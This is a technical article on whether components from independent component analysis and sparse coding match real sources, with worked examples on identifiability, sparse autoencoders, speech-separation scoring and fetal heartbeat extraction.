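# Are learned components real? Evidence from sparse coding and independent component analysis

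## What it means for a learned component to be real

Independent component analysis (ICA) and sparse coding are statistical methods for separating mixed measurements. Scientists use them because their instruments seldom record one process at a time. An electrode on the scalp records a weighted sum of the electrical activity of many brain areas, and a microphone records every sound in the room. The measured activity of a gene can be the sum of the effects of several biological processes. Given a table of such measurements, either method returns a list of components and the strength of each component in each measurement.

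A component is the output of an algorithm. A source is a process in the world that helped generate the data, such as a person speaking or a heart beating. Scientists hope that components match sources, but an algorithm returns components whether they do or not. Himberg and Hyvärinen, in *ICASSO*, note that an ICA algorithm returns as many components as the analyst specifies (the model order) and doesn't indicate which ones deserve attention. It returns them even when the input is pure noise. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, complains that researchers often publish components from scientific data without any validation. Showing that a component matches a source takes evidence beyond the fact that the algorithm returned it.

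### Two speakers and two microphones

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, start from a room in which two people talk at once while two microphones record them from different places. Each recording is a weighted sum of the two voices:

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂

x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

The voices s₁ and s₂ are the sources, x₁ and x₂ are the recordings, and the weights depend on how far each speaker stands from each microphone. In matrix notation the model is x = As, where the mixing matrix A contains the weights. The model leaves out echoes, delays and noise. If we knew the weights, we could solve the two equations for the voices by ordinary algebra. Blind source separation is the harder task of estimating both the weights A and the voices s from the recordings x.

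Some facts about the sources are beyond recovery in this setting, however long the recording runs. Take the weights that Hyvärinen and Oja use in a worked example:

x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂

x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂

If at some instant s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, the microphones read −1 and 1. Halving both of speaker 1's weights and doubling that speaker's signal leaves these readings unchanged, so a loud voice that reaches the microphones faintly is indistinguishable from a quiet voice that reaches them well. The readings also stay the same if speaker 1's weights and signal all change sign, or if the two speakers swap labels along with their weights. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) gives the general form, in which reordering the sources, rescaling them, flipping their signs or shifting them by a constant leaves the measurements unchanged if the mixing matrix and a constant offset change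 to compensate.

Analysts set the scale by convention, usually by giving every component a variance of 1, but the sign and order remain arbitrary. In Hyvärinen and Oja's demonstration, the estimated waveforms came out upside down, which is harmless in most applications. But *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) warns that people who forget these ambiguities may misread their results. The first component listed need not be the most important, and the sign of a component's brain map does not by itself show whether activity in a region rose or fell.

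Under suitable assumptions, the recordings determine the shape of each voice over time and the proportions within each column of the mixing matrix. In the example, speaker 1 reaches both microphones equally strongly, while speaker 2 reaches microphone 1 three times as strongly as microphone 2. Statisticians call such quantities identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions determine them up to order, sign and scale. A component can match a source only up to these differences, so Himberg and Hyvärinen compare components by the absolute value of their correlation, which is unaffected by sign and scale.

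### Three ways of choosing components

Many pairs of A and s produce the same x, so each method needs a further criterion for choosing one. The oldest and simplest criterion is variance, the spread of the data. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) defines the first component in principal component analysis (PCA) as the direction in which the data vary most. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying at right angles to all the earlier ones.

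Sources need not lie at right angles. The columns of the mixing matrix above are (2, 2) and (3, 1). Plotted with microphone 1 on the horizontal axis, they point up at 45 and 18 degrees, 27 degrees apart. If both voices have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, the first principal component points up at about 30 degrees, between the two columns. It summarises the recordings very well, accounting for about 95 per cent of the variance, but it blends the two voices in nearly equal parts and so corresponds to neither speaker.

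ICA looks for components that are as statistically independent as possible, and it doesn't require them to be at right angles. Independence is a stronger property than the lack of correlation that PCA already ensures. Suppose a pair of signals takes the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often. Their correlation is zero, but they are not independent, because if one signal is 1, the other must be 0. Mixing leaves this kind of dependence in the signals, and ICA uses it to separate them. If each voice took all values within a fixed range equally often, a plot of s₁ against s₂ would fill a square. A plot of x₁ against x₂ would fill a slanted parallelogram with edges parallel to the columns of the mixing matrix. Practical algorithms adjust a set of unmixing weights step by step until a numerical measure of independence stops improving, rather than tracing these edges. The approach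 works if at most one source has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

ICA makes components only "as independent as possible." Hyvärinen points out that a linear unmixing has far too few parameters to make the components of arbitrary data fully independent, and that components from real data often remain dependent. He sees little practical value in testing them for independence, because ICA often gives a good decomposition even when its assumptions hold only roughly. He thinks researchers should establish whether the components correspond to real aspects of the data, and how independent the algorithm made them does not settle that.

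Sparse coding rests on a different assumption, namely that only a few of many possible causes are at work in any one data point. The method describes each data point y as a sum of a few elements from a learned dictionary D. The elements are called atoms, and a list of activities z records how strongly each atom contributes. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, write the cost to minimise, summed over all data points, as

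‖y − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_N|)

The left-hand term is the squared difference between the data point and its reconstruction. The right-hand term penalizes activity, which favors descriptions in which most activities are exactly zero, and λ sets the trade-off between this sparsity and accuracy. The algorithm alternates between finding the best activities for the current dictionary and improving the dictionary for those activities. It keeps every atom at length 1 throughout. Otherwise, because of the mixing model's scale ambiguity, it could keep reducing the penalty by lengthening the atoms and shrinking the activities, without changing the reconstruction.

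The penalty itself distorts the result. Suppose an atom fits a data point perfectly at a strength of 3, and λ is 1. The cost (3 − z)² + z is lowest at z = 2.5, so the estimated strength is below the true one. Statisticians call this effect shrinkage.

A more consequential effect appears when the dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more atoms than the data has dimensions. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) explored this case in a model of how the visual cortex might encode natural images. Many combinations of atoms then rebuild the same data point equally well, and the algorithm selects the one with the lowest penalty. Take two-dimensional data and three unit-length atoms, one along each axis and one along the diagonal. The point (1, 1) is the sum of the two axis atoms at strength 1 each, with a total activity of 2. It is also the diagonal atom alone at strength 1.41.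 The diagonal description has the lower penalty, even if two separate processes produced the point by acting at the same moment. If two processes often act together, an algorithm can lower its total penalty by devoting an atom to the pair. Such an atom is an artifact of the objective, because no single process in the world corresponds to it.

### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

The data for sparse coding can be sounds, photographs or the internal state of an artificial neural network. While a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that researchers train to reconstruct those activations from a few active units. Each unit is called a latent, and its atom is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. Classical sparse coding solves a separate optimisation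 problem for every data point. An SAE instead learns to compute each latent's activity as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, with negative results replaced by zero. This makes it practical to use very large datasets, but it sometimes misses the best sparse code. Klindt and colleagues suggest this as one reason why separately trained SAEs do not always learn the same latents.

Language models are now used in healthcare, finance and security, and auditors would like to use the latents to tell what a model is computing. The activity of a latent labelled "false statement" is evidence about the model if the latent matches something the model computes. But if the latent is an artifact of the SAE's objective, an auditor may raise a false alarm when it is active or be reassured without reason when it is inactive.

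### Four claims about a component

When researchers call a component real, they may mean that it is stable, reproducible, or useful, or that it matches a source. Each claim requires different evidence.

Stability is how closely a component recurs when the analyst reruns the algorithm or resamples the same data. It is a serious concern for ICA because most ICA algorithms start from random values and improve them step by step, so different starting values can produce different components. Himberg and Hyvärinen ran ICA repeatedly on a recording of the brain's magnetic field and ranked the components by how reliably they recurred. Components that earlier work had traced to eye movements, the heartbeat and a digital watch ranked near the top. The fourth-ranked component, ahead of the watch, recurred in every repetition of the experiment, but nobody had a physiological explanation for it. Its stability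 is a good reason to look for a source, but does not indicate what the source is or whether one exists.

A component is reproducible if it appears again in an independently collected dataset. This is a harder test than stability because it guards against accidents of one recording session or one person. Hyvärinen proposes that if components are similar enough across separate datasets, one can assume they correspond to something real. He adds that an analyst with only one dataset can divide it into parts. Agreement between the parts is closer to stability, because they share the same instrument, subject and disturbances. Even when the datasets are fully independent, they are analyzed with the same algorithm, so an artifact of its objective can appear in all of them.

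A component is useful if it helps people do something, such as compress data, remove noise or predict another quantity. Usefulness is weak evidence about sources because, if a set of components predicts something well through a weighted sum, almost any remix of them predicts it equally well once the weights are adjusted. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Murphy and colleagues decomposed word statistics in two ways, with a method close to PCA and with a form of sparse coding. The two sets of components predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well, but when people had to make sense of individual components, precision was 46 per cent for the PCA-like set and 92 per cent for the sparse one. Even so, a component that people find easy to name may still be an artefact of the algorithm.

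The claim that a component matches a source is about the world, and testing it requires ground truth, meaning knowledge of the sources obtained independently of the decomposition. In the room with two speakers, an investigator could place a third microphone close to one speaker or ask the other to stop talking. The claim also assumes that sources exist, which is clear for two people in a room but uncertain for photographs or network activations. Klindt and colleagues make this assumption for such data and acknowledge that it is somewhat controversial. Many researchers prefer to say only that one can extract features from the data. A match also doesn't guarantee stability. On a short recording, ICA may isolate a speaker in one run and miss the same speaker in the next.

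A component can be stable, reproducible and useful without matching the source that scientists read into it, as a long dispute in genetics shows. From the late 1970s, Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues applied PCA to gene frequencies from many places and mapped each component. The maps showed smooth gradients across Europe, which the researchers interpreted as traces of ancient population expansions. The gradients are stable because PCA gives a unique answer for a given dataset. They are reproducible because people everywhere tend to resemble their neighbours genetically, and PCA turns that resemblance into a gradient in sample after sample. They are also useful, because geneticists use such components to correct for differences in ancestry when searching for disease genes.

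But *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios*, a review of genetic simulation methods, reports that population geneticists obtained similar gradients from models with no expansion, in which genetic similarity declined with distance. Dyer and Kording explain that when data change gradually over space or time, the directions of greatest variance are waves, whatever process produced the data. Half of one long wave looks like a gradient from one end of the map to the other. The review also covers work by François and colleagues, who simulated a true expansion, the spread of early farmers across Europe. PCA again produced gradients, but they often ran at right angles to the direction the simulated farmers had moved.

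## When sources can be recovered from mixtures in principle

Suppose that a dataset came from independent or sparse sources. Those sources are identifiable if no other set of sources would fit an unlimited amount of such data equally well. If several sets would fit, no algorithm can determine which one produced the data, and a component that matches a source does so by luck. Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which the sources are identifiable.

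*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) gave the classical answer for linear mixtures. In its model, x = As, there are as many measurements x as sources s, and the mixing matrix A is invertible. If the sources are statistically independent and at most one is Gaussian, both A and the sources are identifiable from the measurements.

### From four unknown weights to one unknown angle

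Return to the microphones with x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂, and give each voice a variance of 1. The recordings then have variances of 13 and 5 and a covariance of 7. Those three numbers cannot fix four weights. The following mixture produces the same three numbers, apart from rounding:

x₁ = 3.54u₁ + 0.71u₂

x₂ = 2.12u₁ − 0.71u₂

Here u₁ is the sum of the two voices and u₂ is their difference, each divided by √2. They are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, but each contains both speakers in equal parts. Correlations alone give no reason to prefer s₁ and s₂ to u₁ and u₂.

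Whitening replaces the recordings with two new signals that are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, give a short proof that the matrix linking the sources to the whitened signals must be a rotation, possibly combined with a mirror flip that only changes a sign. The correlations don't determine the rotation, which has one unknown angle with two sources and 2,016 with 64 sources.

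Some statistic other than correlation has to determine the angle, and excess kurtosis is a convenient choice. For a signal y with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average of y⁴ minus 3. A Gaussian signal has an excess kurtosis of 0, and a Laplacian signal has an excess kurtosis of 3. The Laplacian distribution has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, and is a common rough model of speech.

Projecting the whitened recordings onto an axis at an angle θ to the axis of source 1 gives the signal s₁cos θ + s₂sin θ. The excess kurtosis of a sum of independent signals is the sum of their contributions, and multiplying a signal by c multiplies its contribution by c⁴. A Laplacian source has an excess kurtosis of 3, so the total for two of them is 3(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

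| Angle from the axis of source 1 | Two Laplacian sources | Source 1 Laplacian, source 2 Gaussian | Two Gaussian sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 15° | 2.63 | 2.61 | 0 |
| 30° | 1.88 | 1.69 | 0 |
| 45° | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90° | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With two Laplacian sources, kurtosis peaks exactly at the true axes and is lowest halfway between them, so an algorithm can find the sources by turning the axis until kurtosis stops rising. Kurtosis falls between the axes because, by the central limit theorem, a sum of independent signals is usually closer to Gaussian than the signals themselves. With one Laplacian and one Gaussian source, kurtosis still peaks at the Laplacian source, and the Gaussian source must lie at right angles to it.

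With two Gaussian sources the curve is flat, and replacing kurtosis with another statistic would not help. Hyvärinen and Oja show that the data then form a perfectly round cloud, which looks the same from every angle. Factor analysis, an older method related to ICA, has the same problem when its factors are Gaussian, and *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes non-Gaussianity as the solution. Only the Gaussian sources are affected. If two sources out of ten are Gaussian, the data still determine the other eight and the plane that contains the Gaussian pair, but not the axes within that plane.

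Recovery depends on the sources' independence as much as their non-Gaussianity. Two voices might rise and fall in loudness together, as if one volume knob controlled both. If the knob moves in a particular way, each voice has a Laplacian distribution and the two are uncorrelated, yet together they form a round cloud with an excess kurtosis of 3 at every angle. Ribot and colleagues showed that full independence can be relaxed to pairwise mean independence, which requires only that the value of one source never changes the expected value of another. If even one pair violates this requirement, recovery generally fails. Under this weaker assumption, non-Gaussianity is no longer enough, but recovery is possible if every source has a different excess kurtosis. The two voices don't meet that condition because both have an excess kurtosis of 3.

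### Using the order of events in time

Comon's theorem treats each time point as a separate draw from the same distribution, so shuffling the time points of a recording would not change the components. Pearlmutter and Parra find it remarkable that ICA performs so well without using temporal structure.

Temporal structure can also be used to find the angle, even for Gaussian sources. The best-known algorithm that does this is SOBI (second-order blind identification), which removes correlations between signals at many time lags. For example, source 1 might change slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between successive values, while source 2 changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.3. If two perpendicular axes are at an angle θ to the true ones after whitening, the correlation between the signal on one axis and the previous value on the other is (0.3 − 0.9) sin θ cos θ. This correlation is zero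 at the true axes and −0.3 at 45 degrees, so the algorithm rotates the axes until it reaches zero.

If both sources had a correlation of 0.9 at this lag, the expression would be zero at every angle and the lag would give no information. SOBI combines many lags because two sources with the same correlation at one lag may have different correlations at another. It also assumes that different sources are uncorrelated with each other at every lag. *Independent Component Analysis of High-density Scalp EEG Recordings* (Palmer, Makeig and colleagues, 2010) concludes that the brain's electrical sources have some delayed dependence on one another, and that algorithms that try to eliminate it return less realistic components.

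### When mixing is nonlinear

Both approaches require every measurement to be a weighted sum of the sources. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) proved in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that if the mixing function can take any form, infinitely many sets of independent components fit the same data. These sets differ in far more than the order, sign and scale of their components.

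*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes a construction that shows the problem. It keeps the recording x₁ unchanged and replaces each value of x₂ with its percentile among the values x₂ takes when x₁ has the same value. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 whatever x₁ is, so they are independent of x₁. Both recordings can be rebuilt exactly from these two independent components, yet the first is still microphone 1's recording, with both speakers in it. Requiring non-Gaussian components cannot rule this out, because stretching and squeezing a signal's scale can give it any distribution.

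Extra information can restore uniqueness. Some researchers use time structure. Others use an additional observed variable, such as a class label, and assume that the sources are independent of one another once that variable is known.

### More sources than measurements

Comon's condition also does not cover mixtures with more sources than measurements. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) gives the exact condition under which the mixing matrix is still unique. But knowing the matrix is no longer enough to recover the sources. With two microphones and three speakers, for example, there are only two equations for three unknowns at each instant.

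Sparsity can make sources recoverable even when there are fewer mixtures than sources. If only one speaker talks at a time, each data point lies on a line along one column of the mixing matrix, and its position shows who is talking and how loudly. The same applies to a dictionary with at most k atoms active in any data point. If two different codes gave the same data point, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2k atoms that cancels to zero. The codes are therefore unique if no set of 2k or fewer atoms can cancel. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that can cancel, so this condition is written as spark > 2k.

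The dictionary with two axis atoms and a diagonal atom has a spark of 3, because the diagonal atom is a combination of the two axis atoms. Codes with one active atom are unique in this dictionary, but codes with two are not, which is why the point (1, 1) had two descriptions.

Finding the spark means checking enormous numbers of combinations, so researchers often use coherence instead, which is the largest absolute cosine of the angle between any two atoms. The spark is always at least 1 + 1/coherence, so this lower bound is higher when the atoms point in clearly different directions. A dictionary with a coherence of 0.1 has a spark of at least 11, so codes with up to five active atoms are unique.

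All this assumes that the analyst already has the dictionary. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) and Hillar and Sommer (2015) proved that the data can also determine the dictionary if they include enough samples of each support, meaning each set of atoms that can be active together. For example, when k = 2, data points that combine atoms 1 and 2 lie in the plane through the origin that those atoms span. Any two data points share some plane through the origin, so it takes a third point in the same plane to suggest a common pair of atoms. Atoms 1 and 3 span another plane, which crosses the plane of atoms 1 and 2 along the direction of atom 1.

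In general, a support of k atoms needs at least k + 1 samples. With 16 atoms and k = 3, there are 560 supports, so covering them all takes at least 2,240 samples. With 1,000 atoms and k = 10, there are about 10²³ supports, far more than any dataset could cover. But the argument requires only that each atom occur in a set of supports that share no other atom.

### Atoms that always fire together

Suppose atoms 1 and 2 are active only together. If their strengths keep a constant ratio, a single atom can replace the pair, as the diagonal atom did for the point (1, 1). If their strengths vary separately, their contributions fill a plane, but no other support intersects that plane along the direction of either atom. Almost any two directions in the plane can then reconstruct the data with two active atoms, as the true pair does, and more data of the same kind would not help identify the true pair.

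Sometimes only one member of the pair appears alone. Suppose a drum often sounds by itself in a set of recordings, but a cymbal never sounds without the drum. The moments when the drum sounds alone identify its atom. They don't identify the cymbal's atom, because adding any amount of the drum's atom to it still lets two active atoms fit the data. If the musician always strikes the two with the same relative force, the sparsest dictionary has one atom for the drum and one for the drum and cymbal together, but none for the cymbal alone.

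An assumption about how the strengths vary could still separate such a pair, even though counting active atoms cannot. For example, ICA could find the two directions within the plane if the strengths were independent and non-Gaussian.

### A theorem on complete and sparse codes

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) combines nonlinear mixing with sparsity. In its model, an unknown but invertible nonlinear function maps sources z to an input, such as an image. A neural network learns to predict the input's class label, which supplies the extra information that nonlinear ICA requires.

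If the log-odds between any two labels are a weighted sum of the sources, a network that predicts the label probabilities perfectly must produce the same log-odds, which it computes as a weighted sum of its activations. The activations, or at least the part of them that affects the prediction, must then be a linear mixture of the sources, provided the network has at least as many units as there are independent combinations of sources on which the labels depend. With fewer units, this is no longer guaranteed, and the best network's activations are generally a nonlinear function of the sources.

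Zhou and Klindt prove that the individual sources can be recovered from a linear mixture under either of two sets of assumptions. One set applies to a complete code, in which the network has exactly as many units as there are sources. It assumes that the labels generate the sources, which are non-negative and, given the label, independent and exponentially distributed. All labels are equally common and leave the same uncertainty about the sources. The activations are non-negative and have a fixed variance within each class. Among the networks that predict perfectly, training selects the one with the lowest average squared activity. Under these assumptions, each unit carries exactly one source, because mixing two sources would add a positive term to the unit's squared activity, and there are no negative values to offset it.

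A sparse code can have more sources than units. This case assumes that the sources generate the label, that at most k of them are active at once, and that the label depends on them only through a smaller set of weighted sums whose matrix has a spark above 2k. The activations then determine every source, provided the matrix from sources to activations is known. In practice, a dictionary-learning algorithm has to find that matrix, which again requires data with sufficiently varied supports.

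Zhou and Klindt simulated the sparse case with 16 sources, 8 units, and one, two or three sources active at a time. They chose the active sources at random, so no two were always active together. Sparse decoding recovered the sources almost perfectly when given the mixing matrix. Dictionary learning, which had to learn the matrix, reached a mean correlation of about 0.86 with the true sources when one was active at a time, and did worse with two or three.

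### Where the theorems stop

The figure of 0.86 comes from the easiest case for dictionary learning, in which every data point is a multiple of a single atom. Perfect recovery is possible there in theory, so the shortfall probably comes from the distortion caused by the sparsity penalty and an optimiser that stopped at a poor solution. Zhou and Klindt's proofs assume that training reaches the best possible solution, but real training may not. In their simulations of the complete case, only 3 of 10 runs separated the individual sources to a mean correlation of 0.90 within a million updates. With a moderate penalty on large weights, all 10 runs did so from the same starting points.

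ICA algorithms can also stop at a local optimum, a setting that no small adjustment improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere. This cannot happen with the kurtosis curve for two Laplacian sources, because its only peaks are at the true axes. When there are more sources than sensors, an algorithm can still extract signals one at a time by maximising a criterion such as kurtosis, but *Contrasts, Independent Component Analysis, and Blind Deconvolution* raises the question of whether some peaks match no source.

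The data may also violate the model's assumptions, and the theorems include no test for this. When Zhou and Klindt gave their simulated sources random signs, violating the assumption that sources are never negative, the mean correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.05. Training still finished and returned five units. Zhou and Klindt think the largest gap in their theory is whether real data have a true sparse generating process.

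An algorithm that maximises kurtosis returns two components even when both sources are Gaussian and recovery is impossible. The measured excess kurtosis would be zero at every angle only if the recording were infinitely long. With 1,000 independent samples, chance typically moves it by about 0.15 in either direction, so it varies with the angle, and the algorithm stops at a peak.

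## Speech recordings and fetal heartbeats: separation where the sources are known

With speech and fetal heartbeats, investigators can check whether a component from a real recording matches a source, because they can record a source separately. Comon's theorem cannot show that such a match exists.

The easiest speech mixtures to separate are made on a computer by adding clean recordings of several people with fixed weights. In these instantaneous mixtures, each measurement depends only on the sources at that moment. Vincent, Gribonval and Févotte (2006), in *Performance Measurement in Blind Audio Source Separation*, report that many algorithms separate them almost perfectly if there is no noise and there are as many mixtures as sources. The model x = As holds exactly in this case because the experimenter used it to make the mixtures.

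### Echoes turn weights into filters

In a real room, a voice reaches the microphone directly and then again after bouncing off the walls and ceiling. An echo that travels 3.4 metres farther than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds later, or 160 samples later at 16,000 samples per second. Each mixing weight therefore becomes a filter, which is a list of weights for the current and earlier values of the voice:

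x₁(t) = Σ a₁₁(τ)s₁(t − τ) + Σ a₁₂(τ)s₂(t − τ)

Each sum runs over the delays τ. Engineers call this a convolutive mixture. If the echoes last a quarter of a second, each speaker-microphone pair needs 4,000 numbers instead of one, which the algorithm may have to estimate from only a short recording. The scale ambiguity also grows, because muffling a voice and sharpening the room's filters to compensate leaves the recordings unchanged. An algorithm may therefore recover the right speaker with the wrong timbre.

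The usual approach treats each frequency separately, because a filter changes only the loudness and timing of a steady tone. The algorithm cuts the recordings into short overlapping windows and measures the strength and phase of each frequency in each window. *Convolutive Audio Source Separation using Robust ICA* (2017) writes the result as X(f,t) = A_f S(f,t), which is an ordinary instantaneous mixture within each frequency band f. The approximation is good if the windows are long compared with the echoes. The algorithm then runs ICA in each band and converts the separated bands back into sound.

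But ICA returns its components in arbitrary order, and it now does so separately in every band. Component 1 may be the first speaker at 500 hertz and the second at 520 hertz. With two speakers and 513 bands, there are 2⁵¹² ways to assemble two tracks, and only one of them gives two complete voices. Because of this permutation problem, the separation can be perfect in every band while each assembled track contains frequencies from both speakers and matches neither.

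ICA applied to each band separately cannot detect this error, so engineers add assumptions about how the bands of one source are related. *Consistent Independent Low-Rank Matrix Analysis for Determined Blind Source Separation* (2020) describes two of them. Independent vector analysis assumes that all the frequencies of a source are active at the same times, which is roughly true when a person starts and stops talking. Low-rank models assume that a few spectral patterns, such as the notes of a piano, recur throughout the source. *Consistent ICA* (2020) instead uses the overlap between windows. Values computed from overlapping windows constrain one another, and a wrongly assembled track generally violates those constraints. These methods only partly avoid the permutation problem. *A Dynamic Algorithm for Blind Separation of Convolutive Sound Mixtures* (2007) reports satisfactory separation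 of speech and music in a real room, but calls realistic settings challenging.

### Scoring a component against its source

When two people talk at once in a real room, the microphones don't record either voice cleanly. In *Evaluation of Blind Signal Separation Methods*, Schobben, Torkkola and Smaragdis solved this by recording each speaker alone through all the microphones and then adding the recordings. Sound waves also add in air, so the sum is what the microphones would have picked up if both had spoken together. The silent speaker has to stay in the room because a person's body affects the echoes, and the method does not work for speakers who move around.

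If the experimenter knows the mixing matrix A and the algorithm returns an unmixing matrix W, the product WA shows how much of each source every component contains. Perfect separation leaves exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column. The Amari index measures how far WA departs from this pattern. For each row, the analyst adds the absolute values of the entries, divides by the largest of these values and subtracts 1, then does the same for each column. Adding these results and dividing by 2n(n − 1), where n is the number of sources, gives a score from 0 (perfect) to 1.

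Take the recordings x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂ again, and suppose that an algorithm returns

y₁ = −0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂ = s₁ + 0.1s₂

y₂ = 0.45x₁ − 0.35x₂ = 0.2s₁ + s₂

The rows contribute 0.1 and 0.2, and the columns contribute 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing the total of 0.6 by 4 gives an Amari index of 0.15. Engineers also call the index inter-symbol interference, although Vincent and colleagues use that name for a variant that squares the entries and uses only the rows. That variant gives 0.01 for y₁ and 0.04 for y₂.

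Both versions require a known mixing matrix and an algorithm that unmixes with fixed weights. Vincent and colleagues wanted scores that work for any algorithm, so they compared the signals themselves. Their method, which engineers use through the BSS_EVAL toolkit, splits a component into parts. The target is the part that the true source explains, and the interference is the further part that the other sources explain. If a recording of the microphone noise exists, the method separates that too. The remainder is "artifact", meaning sound that the processing added, such as burbling.

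Suppose that a different algorithm returns s₁ + 0.1s₂ + 0.2b, where b is a burble unrelated to either voice. If s₁, s₂ and b all have a variance of 1, the energies of target, interference and artifact are in the proportions 1, 0.01 and 0.04. Each score is 10 times the base-10 logarithm of an energy ratio, in decibels (dB):

| Score | Energy ratio | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Source-to-distortion ratio (SDR) | target / all errors | 1 / 0.05, or 13 dB |
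| Source-to-interference ratio (SIR) | target / interference | 1 / 0.01, or 20 dB |
| Sources-to-artifacts ratio (SAR) | everything except artifact / artifact | 1.01 / 0.04, or 14 dB |

Separate scores are useful because some methods, especially those designed for more sources than microphones, remove the other voices well but add a lot of burbling noise, which listeners often find more annoying than a faint second voice. *30+ Years of Source Separation Research* (2025) describes two further checks, which are the error rate of a speech recogniser run on the component and the ratings of human listeners.

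### How the distortion ratio can be inflated

Before computing any of these ratios, the analyst must decide which differences from the true source to allow. Vincent and colleagues suggest allowing only a change of volume for high-fidelity music, because filtering alters the timbre of instruments. For speech they would allow some filtering, because muffled speech is usually still intelligible. The BSS_EVAL function that most researchers came to use allows any fixed filter up to 512 samples long. It finds the filter that makes the true source most like the component, then scores the component against the filtered source.

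Le Roux, Wisdom and colleagues (2018) argue in *SDR* that this makes the score misleading, especially for separation from a single microphone. Suppose a source consists of a low tone and a high tone of equal energy, and the algorithm loses the high tone completely. A filter can remove the high tone from the reference too, which leaves a nearly perfect match and an almost unlimited SDR. Le Roux and colleagues propose a scale-invariant SDR that corrects only for a change of volume, and this component scores 0 dB on it.

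They also tested real speech, using a filter they designed to remove all but a couple of narrow frequency bands from a man's recorded sentence. The result scored 11.6 dB on the BSS_EVAL ratio and −4.7 dB on the scale-invariant one. In a second test, they deleted more and more frequencies from a slightly noisy recording. The BSS_EVAL ratio stayed between 10 and 15 dB until almost nothing was left, and at one point it rose.

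Published rankings may be less affected than these cases suggest. For seven neural-network systems with both scores on a standard speech test, the BSS_EVAL ratio was 0.3 to 0.5 dB higher than the scale-invariant one, and both ranked the systems in the same order. But all of these systems produced good-sounding speech, and Le Roux and colleagues expect larger discrepancies with poorer ones. They note that many papers had claimed superiority on differences of about 0.1 dB. Allowing for a filter still makes sense in an echoing room if the reference is the clean voice, since the microphones never receive that voice unfiltered. Scheibler (2021), in *SDR — Medium Rare with Fast Computations*, trained neural networks on the BSS_EVAL ratio and found that even longer filters may help.

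### The fetal heartbeat

Electrodes on a pregnant woman's abdomen pick up the electrical activity of the fetal heart, but the signal is rarely stronger than 20 microvolts. The mother's heartbeat is much stronger and occupies the same frequencies, so filtering by frequency cannot remove it.

De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle (2000), in *Fetal Electrocardiogram Extraction by Blind Source Subspace Separation*, explain why the instantaneous model suits this problem. Electrical signals cross the body so quickly that, at a typical 250 to 500 samples per second, they reach all the electrodes at effectively the same moment. The tissue between heart and electrode behaves like a resistor, so it weakens the signal without adding echoes. The model therefore needs only one weight for each source signal at each electrode, and the permutation problem does not arise.

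However, one heart can produce several components. From a distance, the mother's heart acts like an electrical dipole that rotates during each beat, and it takes three signals to describe its direction and strength. The number of signals needed for the fetal heart changes during pregnancy. De Lathauwer and colleagues therefore tried to separate groups of components, one for each heart, and treated the choice of axes within a group as medically irrelevant.

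The heartbeat recording lasted one minute and came from eight electrodes, five on the abdomen and three farther from the fetus. PCA returned two clean maternal components and two clean fetal ones, but the rest of the mother's signal was mixed with noise in one component and with the fetal heartbeat in another. ICA recovered all three maternal components and two fetal ones, one of them slightly cleaner than its PCA counterpart. It also returned a slow signal that might have come from breathing.

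De Lathauwer and colleagues then simulated twins by delaying the two fetal components, giving them new weights and adding them to the recording. ICA found two components for the first fetus and one for the second. The simulation shows that the algorithm can handle an additional source, but not that real twins fit the model, because the simulated twin was made from ICA components and mixed exactly as ICA assumes. They judged the result for the real recording from the waveforms and cautioned that their database was too limited for firm conclusions.

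### Checking against an electrode on the fetal scalp

During labour, a doctor can attach a spiral electrode to the fetus's scalp and record the heartbeat directly. PhysioNet's *Abdominal and Direct Fetal ECG Database* (2012) contains five-minute recordings from five women in labour, each with four abdominal signals and a simultaneous scalp signal. Software located every fetal heartbeat in the scalp signal, and cardiologists verified the locations. The algorithm under test receives only the abdominal signals, so the scalp signal provides independent ground truth for the timing of each beat.

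Martinek, Kahankova and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Effectiveness of ICA and PCA in Extraction of Fetal ECG*, combined these five recordings with seven similar ones. After ICA, another algorithm matched the amplitude and timing of the maternal heartbeat in two outputs and subtracted one from the other. The whole procedure detected 7,933 fetal beats correctly, missed 143 and reported 91 false ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of true beats found with the share of detections that were correct, was 98.55 per cent. The same procedure with PCA instead of ICA scored 98.56 per cent.

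The comparison between the two methods is less reliable than the reported precision implies. For every recording, the published tables list the same number of correct detections for both methods but different numbers of missed beats. These figures are inconsistent, because correct detections and misses should add up to the number of true beats, which is the same for both methods. Martinek and colleagues also selected fragments in which the scalp electrode had not lost contact. On a separate public collection of recordings, the F1 score fell to 91.16 per cent with ICA and 89.63 per cent with PCA. Almost every detection was still correct, but the ICA version missed about 16 per cent of the beats.

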